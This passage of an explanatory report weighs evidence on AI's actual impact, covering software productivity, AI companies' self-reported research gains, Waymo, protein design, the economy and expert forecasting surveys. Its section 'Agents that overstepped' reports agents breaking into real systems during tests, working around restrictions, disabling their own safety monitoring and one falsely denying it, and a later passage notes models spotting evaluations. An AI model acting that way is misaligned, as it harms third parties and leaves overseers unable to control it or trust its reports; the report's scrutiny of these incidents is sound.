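Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The model depends on how well one can replace the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. It is zero for left and right shoes, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones. Demirer and colleagues estimate that it is 0.25 in software, which is quite close to the shoes. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, which is an assumption to keep the sums simple, the output of a stage is

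Y = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

where X is the work arriving from the previous stage and H is human effort. The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, as 1 − 1/0.25. If AI doubles X and people do no more than before, Y rises by 21%. If AI makes X infinite, Y rises by only 26%. Once code is plentiful, writing it even faster achieves almost nothing until somebody speeds up the human part.

There may also be a shortage of users. Demirer and colleagues tracked four large app marketplaces and found that more new apps had appeared since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share of new apps never reached even a modest audience. People may not want these apps, or may not have found them yet.

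Counting releases probably understates the benefit, though. A release can contain one small fix or a year of improvements, and developers who write far more code may be putting more into each. The study also leaves out most of the software that companies build for internal use, where AI could be helping a lot. And the 26% ceiling holds only while people remain the limiting factor, but AI can take over the human stages, as it is already doing with code review.

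### What AI companies report about themselves

The companies that build the best models are also among their heaviest users, so their own figures should show AI at work under very favourable conditions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that in October the company's agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

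EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that delivers a model's answers to users. With rates this far apart, the average can rise just because people hand over different tasks. If the agents did only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from 20% to 50% of the tasks, overall success would climb from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

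That possibility is realistic. OpenAI noted a marked increase in the use of agents for monitoring runs in a September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). But researchers were also delegating more ambitious work, which would tend to lower the success rate. The agents' real improvement could be larger or smaller than the published figures imply.

A company's measurements of its own AI can mislead in other ways too. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If most of those were failures, the published success rates are too high. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks also needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI disclosed this itself, and its November figures count only tasks that agents finished alone.

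Some of the most striking numbers measure activity. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. An agent that runs all night without making progress adds as much to that figure as one that finds an important bug. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' judgement. But they also credited the company's coding agent with some of the key ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

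The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI presumably pays much less than that for its own models, but a small clinic that wants a booking system would have to pay list price.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of the work from a broad prompt while people supervised. The estimate gives more weight to tasks that would take people longer, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

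The 26% is the share of the work that Claude leads, not a gain in speed. If Claude did that share instantly and people did everything else at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, since supervising Claude takes time.

Anthropic estimated in an August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In an outside assessment published in November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. The Rundown AI points out that the assessment wasn't a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted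 much of the evidence METR found most informative.

Experts also disagree about how much a rise in staff productivity speeds up AI progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall pace would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes that to mean roughly a 40-fold gain and argues that about fivefold would be enough. With estimates that far apart, readers couldn't tell how soon a company's next model would arrive, even if its published productivity figures were accurate.

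Good judgement about what to try next may be the scarcest input. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports on an Anthropic experiment that used difficult moments from real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. It was improving quickly, though the researchers it was compared with had sometimes chosen badly themselves.

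People surveyed outside these two companies also report large gains. In May, METR (2026) reported that the typical respondent to its survey felt three times as fast with AI but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey, perhaps because they had in mind the 16 developers who felt faster with AI but worked more slowly.

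### Cars, proteins and a lung drug

Physical work is useful as evidence because outsiders can often see the results. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The analysis is the company's own, but it would be hard to hide many injuries on public roads.

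On 11 November, however, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026, but its cars kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

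Waymo's cars can be much safer than people on average and still mishandle a situation that almost any human driver would understand. Because the cars run the same software, several of them also tend to make the same mistake. After several drove into a closed road, the whole fleet had to leave the freeways, whereas the police would have dealt with a human driver individually. Passengers whose trips needed a freeway lost the service overnight.

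OpenAI showed that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, a job usually done by specialised models. The company's announcement, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), describes laboratory tests in which proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five targets. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026) that about 11% of the designs bound their targets.

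An 11% success rate is useful in a laboratory that can test many designs at once, though it would be terrible for a booking assistant. If every design had an independent 11% chance, a batch of 20 would contain at least one that worked about 90% of the time. In practice some targets are harder than others, so a batch for a hard target could fail completely. To become a medicine, a protein that binds to its target also has to be safe, reach the right part of the body and make patients better.

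Those later steps can take years, as they have for the drug rentosertib. Insilico Medicine used AI to find this treatment for lung scarring and had settled on the molecule by 2021. On 9 September 2026 it dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last big test before approval. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, September 2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

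If that is right, patients will be able to get the drug in 2029 or 2030, eight or nine years after the AI work was finished. Rentosertib dates from an early generation of AI. Better models might pick candidates that fail less often, which would save the years that companies now spend on drugs that don't work, but they wouldn't make this trial finish sooner. Anyone who says in 2026 that AI will soon cure a disease should therefore be able to name a drug already in human trials, or explain which trials they expect regulators to shorten.

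### Running errands

There is less evidence about everyday errands, although these are what most people would give an all-powerful assistant to do first. Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on the practical details of voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

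Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been switched off, because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft has since improved Copilot's answers about elections. These questions were harder than most because voting rules change often and vary by place. But the correct answers were public, and a voter given the wrong date could have missed the chance to vote.

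To book or buy something, an assistant has to act on such answers. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that consumer agents for booking trips and ordering meals had struggled to catch on in 2025, but models have improved a great deal since. Low usage is also poor evidence about ability, since many people may not want to give a chatbot their credit card.

A good test of a shopping assistant would report wrong purchases separately from failures to buy anything, because failing to find a flight wastes ten minutes, while buying a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city costs the user the fare. Two assistants could both complete 95% of errands, but one that reported failure on the other 5% would be far more useful than one that bought the wrong thing. The test should also use real shops, where websites change, products sell out and automated visitors are sometimes blocked, and it should count how often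 the user had to step in.

### Agents that overstepped

Between July and October 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had done things nobody had asked for. OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, October 2026). *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had connected the test to the internet by mistake. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

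Other cases involved more ordinary instructions. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, it had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Later that month, OpenAI described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents' actions could be harmless over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

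The incidents are partly evidence of ability, because a weak system couldn't have broken into anything. They also show that persistence can be both useful and dangerous. Users want an agent to keep going when a web page fails to load, but to stop when access is deliberately blocked. Someone who asks for concert tickets doesn't want the assistant to break into the ticket seller's database, but wouldn't think to forbid it.

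It's hard to say how common such behaviour is. Nineteen cases would be very few among billions of agent runs, but nobody has published the total number of runs. Many of the cases happened in tests that gave the agents unusual freedom or had safeguards turned off. But the companies can only disclose what they have noticed. In one July case, a small Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia, and it took two months for anyone to detect and report it, as Fortune described in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

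The companies did respond, even when this disrupted their own work. OpenAI shut down part of its training system on 20 July after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused some training for two weeks, according to its September report. There is also some evidence of progress. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, replayed one of the worst incidents with several models and found that newer Claude models attacked less often (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). But those models also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may appear only in tests.

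### The economy as a whole

If AI assistants could already do most of what people wanted, economists would expect to see changes in how people spend their working hours, in employment and eventually in output. More than 70% of programmers in a 2026 survey that He and colleagues cite said they used AI daily, but that figure could include people who use it for only ten minutes a day.

A rough calculation shows how much AI's effect on productivity depends on how widely it is used. If AI now helped with 20% of working hours and saved a quarter of the time in each, it would free 5% of the economy's labour. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT appeared, that is a little over 1% a year, which is a lot in a rich country where productivity often grows by 1% to 2% a year. Even so, economists would struggle to separate it from the effects of other changes in those years. If AI helped with only 5%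 of hours, nobody could detect the effect.

Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index, a report on how people use Claude, found that the model's success rate fell as tasks got longer. Adjusting for success rates and the importance of each task changed the estimates of how exposed different jobs are to AI. For example, Claude could do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. Estimates that count every task people have tried with AI will overstate what it can do in some occupations.

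The most worrying employment figures come from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers have mostly reduced hiring rather than laid people off.

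AI is a possible cause, since hiring would slow if companies were replacing junior staff first. But the decline began in spring 2023, when the best chatbots were only weeks or months old and agents barely worked. Interest rates had just risen sharply, and technology firms were recovering from a hiring spree. AI can hardly explain how the decline began, though it may explain more of it now. A better test would compare similar occupations that differ in how much of their work AI can do, and check whether the gap between them widened as the models improved.

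Todd was right that AI has had no large effect on GDP so far. Defenders of the bolder claims reply that effects lag behind abilities, as they did with electric motors. Computers are another precedent. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow observed that heavy spending on computers wasn't showing up in productivity statistics. Research cited by He and colleagues found that this spending paid off only where firms also reorganised their work and trained their staff.

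The study by He and colleagues offers some direct support for the lag explanation. Even a keen company with unlimited AI tools took ten months to reach its target, and developers' output tended to rise with their cumulative use of AI. But the average developer's gain was nearly flat, at 1.32 times after three months, 1.27 after six and 1.41 after nine. The heaviest users were already producing about three times as much as before in their first month with AI, and stayed near that level through the ninth. If lags were the only explanation, these gains would presumably have kept rising.

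People can also blame lags for any disappointing result indefinitely. Anyone who does should say how long the lag will last and what will change first. For instance, they might predict that by the end of 2028, software releases per developer will have doubled, or that firms that adopted agents in 2025 will clearly outperform similar firms that waited. If neither happens, the lag was probably not the main problem.

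### Models that outsiders can't test

Judging AI by its deployed systems might also underestimate what it can do, because the strongest models aren't deployed. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The gap between what the companies have and what the public can try may therefore grow.

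So when Altman said in July that OpenAI was close to making a genie, he may have been thinking of a system that nobody outside the company had used. He would then have had better information than his listeners, but they couldn't check whether he had interpreted it correctly. He could have misjudged the system even after using it, as the developers in METR's trial misjudged tools that they were using themselves. And if a model is too dangerous to release, the public can't use it, however capable it is.

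Outsiders can sometimes check a model's work without having access to the model. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal system, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Readers could examine each argument, but they couldn't tell how many problems the system had failed to solve, how much it had cost to run or how much help it had received. They therefore learned far more about the system's best work than about its reliability.

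For most other work, the public depends on what the companies decide to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on AI doing AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them the kind of access its internal risk teams have. If the evaluators can publish their findings without redactions, that would be a big improvement on METR's November assessment.

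Access alone wouldn't be enough, because a model may behave differently when a task looks like a test. The UK AI Security Institute examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). Evaluators would get better evidence by also studying records of ordinary work, including tasks staff gave up on, using a sample the company didn't choose.

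## What do independent experts expect, and how accurate have they been?

People outside the AI companies can't test the strongest models, but they can forecast what AI will do and later check their forecasts against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has collected such forecasts since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

### Who is on the panel

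Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and technical staff at leading AI companies. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament held by a US intelligence research agency.

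Panelists receive new questions every month. If the answer is a number, such as a benchmark score, they give a median, meaning they think the result is equally likely to be above or below it. Often they also give a low figure and a high figure, with a 25% chance that the result falls below the low one and a 25% chance that it exceeds the high one. They also explain their reasoning. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

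Anyone can look up the answers to most of the questions later, but a precisely worded question can exclude a closely related event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's newest models. That didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them. Vaguer questions, such as whether AGI exists, have no official answer, so LEAP asks panelists to predict how the panel itself will vote.

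In the first three surveys, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would use 7% of US electricity and assist with 18% of American working hours, up from about 4% in late 2024. Those are big changes, but the heads of the AI companies were talking about human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Murphy and colleagues concluded that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of that. The public expected even less change than the experts did.

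The experts' forecasts varied widely around the medians. The median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

### A median of 2050, with a condition attached

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth survey, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with human performance in 2025, and running it may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

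The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

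The experts' median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. Someone who held exactly these views would put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, which is half of the 80% chance that it arrives this century. The chance wouldn't reach 50% until about 2057.

LEAP's definition of AGI is fairly close to the middle reading of Altman's genie. Both cover every kind of remote job, but Altman's genie has a deadline of July 2028. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 presumably gives it only a few per cent by July 2028.

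The panel was more open to AI having a very large effect. In the same survey, panelists compared AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of older technologies, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Experts gave a 35% chance to a "technology of the century", such as electricity. They gave 24% to a "technology of the millennium", where Murphy and colleagues place the industrial revolution, and 11% to something as momentous as the rise of humans. The last two add up to a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040, up from 32% in the summer of 2025. So the panel seems to think AI could transform the economy without passing LEAP's strict test for AGI.

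A later survey, in June and July, is more relevant to the genie because panelists had to assume rapid progress. In LEAP's rapid scenario, AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert still expected 500,000 deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050, down from about 2.5 million in 2023. The forecast if progress is slow was 1.65 million. With rapid progress, advanced economies would grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% recently.

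These are huge improvements, but they don't suggest that AI could grant any wish, since three diseases would still kill half a million people twenty years after machines caught up with the best doctors and engineers. Many panelists wrote that the main obstacles were poverty and inadequate health systems. They were also unsure of their forecasts, and the median expert gave a one in ten chance that growth in advanced economies would reach 10% or more.

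### A vote share reported as a probability

In their first report, Murphy and colleagues misdescribed the number people were most likely to quote. Panelists had read three descriptions of AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but panelists had actually estimated what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each description at the end of 2030.

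That is a forecast of a vote share. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win, and nobody would report this as a 55% chance of winning.

Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to an online forum, spotted the problem, and the pseudonymous writer titotal worked through the arithmetic in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, and 10% would choose it even if it didn't. Her best forecast of the vote share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 10%, or about 28%. If she had instead forecast a 23% vote share, she would have been giving rapid progress only about a 16% chance.

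Her best answer is 28% only because LEAP scores this question by squared error, which rewards forecasting the average result. If LEAP scored by the size of the error without squaring it, her best answer would be 10%, the more likely of the two results she has in mind.

Hardly anybody works this out in the middle of a survey. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster on the panel has said he misread it. The 23% therefore probably mixes forecasts of a vote with people's own probabilities, and nobody can now separate the two.

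The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Asking about a vote was reasonable, because nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" until somebody decides whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, argued that the mistake didn't greatly affect its main findings, and titotal agreed that the rest of the report was still valid. The suggested fix was to ask panelists for their own probability first, and then for their forecast of the vote.

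The AGI question in the eighth survey is better because panelists answer it with a probability, but it still depends on a vote. A panelist who was certain that AGI would arrive, but suspected that experts would keep disagreeing about the definition, could honestly answer 80%.

The three descriptions may also have affected the answers. Even in the "slow" description, AI can book a week's family holiday and handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and some household robots can load a dishwasher. Bouchard objected that this was already aggressive. Panelists only had to choose the closest match, so those who expected less progress could still pick "slow", but a scale that starts so high may make faster progress seem more normal than it is.

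### How much the wording matters

The wording of a question can shift experts' forecasts by decades. Katja Grace's group surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 participants. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

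An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation. The forecast date for automating all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, yet it was 69 years later. Perhaps people think of computer tests when asked about tasks, but of jobs like dentistry when asked about occupations.

Researchers also tend to give earlier dates when asked to name the year when the chance will reach 50% than when asked to estimate the chance for a given year. Each researcher supplies only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a full curve to each set of three points and then combine the curves into one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement.

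The most extreme case comes from a 2023 survey by the institute behind LEAP, which asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" next to examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Very small probabilities are unusually hard to think about, so answers about AGI should depend less on how the question is asked, but 2047 and 2050 are still rough estimates.

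Changes in forecasts over time are more informative, as long as the wording of the questions stays the same. AI Impacts asked researchers nearly identical questions in 2022 and 2023. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, a shift that Sarma and colleagues also report, and the date for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Both shifts happened in the year when ChatGPT became famous.

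Comparing forecasts can easily mislead when their questions are worded differently. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of even odds by 2040 to 2050 for machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. LEAP's date of 2050 is similar, but its AGI has to beat the top tenth of professionals in every desk job. Because that target is much harder, expectations of AI progress have risen even though the dates are close.

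Other surveys have asked about methods instead of dates. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a panel report on the future of AI research in March 2025. Of the 475 people who answered its survey, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Even if they are right, AGI could still come soon, because companies keep changing their methods as well as scaling them up.

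*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, collected economists' predictions of how AI will affect the American economy. At least five of its authors also wrote LEAP's first report, so it isn't a separate check on LEAP. Within LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of economists and computer scientists, and few of these were statistically significant.

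### Forecasts against outcomes

LEAP's mid-century forecasts will stay untested for a long time, but events have already overtaken some of its nearer-term ones. The table also includes forecasts from an earlier survey, which Epoch AI helped analyse, and from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. Todd collected most of the outcome figures.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (median expert, 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
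| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert, late 2025) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |
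| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion by the end of 2025 (median of 421 forecasters) | $30.4 billion |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most LEAP forecasters) | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | No large effect by now (most forecasters) | No large effect so far |

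Experts, superforecasters and the public all underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and all three groups expected it to reach between 3 and 4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR announced a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert also expected AI to take until 2030 to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, November's 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours, which would reach eight hours around January 2027 at the current pace.

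Some of the misses are less dramatic than they look. The programming score came from only 15 problems, as a reader noted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The experts had in effect expected AI to solve two of them in 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, the number they expected for 2030. That is still a big miss, but luck on a couple of problems could have made it look much smaller or larger.

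The revenue forecast is harder to excuse. The 421 forecasters found the survey mainly through X and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were probably among the most bullish forecasters, yet they expected only about half the revenue that the companies achieved. The survey gave an out-of-date starting figure, which explains part of the error. But Epoch AI calculated that even with the right figure and a threefold rise, which was at the high end of what people were assuming, the forecast would have been about $19 billion.

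In that survey, people who expected AGI-like machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference could easily have been chance. So a person's date for AGI is a poor guide to how well they will forecast next year.

The same pattern appeared before LEAP, in a long 2022 tournament where experts and superforecasters made predictions about risks to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall and much more accurate than educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress.

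### Scoring a probability

Most forecasts in such tournaments are probabilities, and a probability between 0% and 100% is never simply right or wrong. Forecasters often grade them with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and what happened:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster who scores above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time.

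Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem by December 2027. AI did, so he scores (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86. A 60% forecast would have scored (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. If the event had not happened, the 7% forecast would have scored 0.005 and the 60% forecast 0.36. Squaring the error makes the penalty for a wrong forecast much larger when the forecaster was confident.

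LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. It would be unfair to call this the better forecast, because it allowed twelve more years and didn't require AI to solve the problem alone.

One very bad score doesn't prove that a forecast was foolish. If the true chance was 7%, a forecaster who said 7% would still get that 0.86 about one time in 14. Many scores are better evidence, but only if the forecasts can fail independently. Forecasts about AI tend to fail together, because if models improve faster than a forecaster expected, she will probably be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue, so those three misses are closer to one mistake than to three.

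Scoring forecasts early also makes cautious forecasters look worse than they are. Suppose someone gives each of five events a 20% chance of happening by 2040. One happens in 2026, and the other four never do. Her 20% was right, because one in five events happened. But in 2026 only that event can be scored, and her Brier score (lower is better) is 0.64. The other four can't be scored until 2040, when they each score 0.04 and bring her average down to 0.16.

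This applies to the FrontierMath and Millennium Prize results, which AI achieved years before the forecast dates. Any forecasts for 2030 or 2054 that are too optimistic won't show up as errors for years. It doesn't apply to the forecasts about revenue or work tasks, which had deadlines in 2025 and 2026 and were too low.

### Too slow on AI, about right on the economy

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one, which continued. He also misunderstood how benchmark scores rise. On a test that models mostly fail, going from 2% to 4% is about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%. If a forecaster sees a gain of two points and expects another two next year, the forecast will be far too low.

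Predicting a midpoint between trends is usually good practice. Superforecasters made their reputations on elections, wars and treaties, where dramatic change is rare and people who predict it are usually wrong. The same habit works poorly when something doubles every few months, which may be why they underestimated AI by more than the AI researchers did.

GDP growth in a rich country, by contrast, rarely changes by more than a few percentage points from one year to the next, so a cautious forecast of "about the same as last year" is hard to beat. An accurate GDP forecast is therefore less impressive than an accurate FrontierMath forecast would have been.

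Some forecasters may also have been right for the wrong reason. A person who expected weak AI and a stable labour market was right about the labour market but underestimated AI. Had she known how capable AI would become, she might have wrongly predicted mass unemployment. LEAP panelists' answers about the rapid scenario suggest that most of them wouldn't have made that prediction, since they expected only 5% growth even twenty years after AI had matched the best humans.

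The people who were best at predicting AI's abilities seem to have been worse at predicting politics and culture. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo expected chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents. These technical forecasts mostly held up, but his forecasts about politics and culture mostly failed. Nardo argues that forecasters did well on technology because they extended straight lines on graphs even when the results sounded like science fiction, and that politics has no such lines to extend.

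Epoch AI's 421 forecasters underestimated revenue but overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. They expected 2%, and the actual figure was only about 0.6%. A claim that AI is about to transform the economy depends on both what AI will be able to do and how society will react, and nobody in these surveys has shown that they can forecast both.

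### Patel and Erdil

All of LEAP's answers about AGI date from before September 2026, when AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. At least one well-known commentator, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, has changed his mind since. Epoch AI quotes his earlier view that models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics did. At the start of 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason.

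Two weeks later, Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), in which the researcher Ege Erdil was less convinced. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself quickly enough to become better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

These forecasts are closer together than they sound. Most people would not call a one-in-five chance of such an explosion within about two years sceptical. Full automation is also a harder target than matching experts, since it presumably includes plumbing and surgery, so someone could accept both Patel's date for matching experts and Erdil's date for full automation. Erdil used to argue that the wait would be several decades, but his date is now earlier than LEAP's median of 2050, which is for a less demanding event.

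They probably disagree mainly about how far AI's success in mathematics will spread. AI research has some of the advantage of computer-checked proofs, because a program can measure whether a new training method works. But a big training run can take months and cost a fortune, so researchers can't try ten thousand of them and keep the best. Patel's forecast is reasonable if AI can learn from small, cheap experiments which large ones are worth running. Otherwise the wait could be much longer, even if AI proves many more theorems.

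Erdil's forecast will be easy to score. If the explosion happens before 2029, his 20% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.64, and if it doesn't, 0.04.

### When expertise helps

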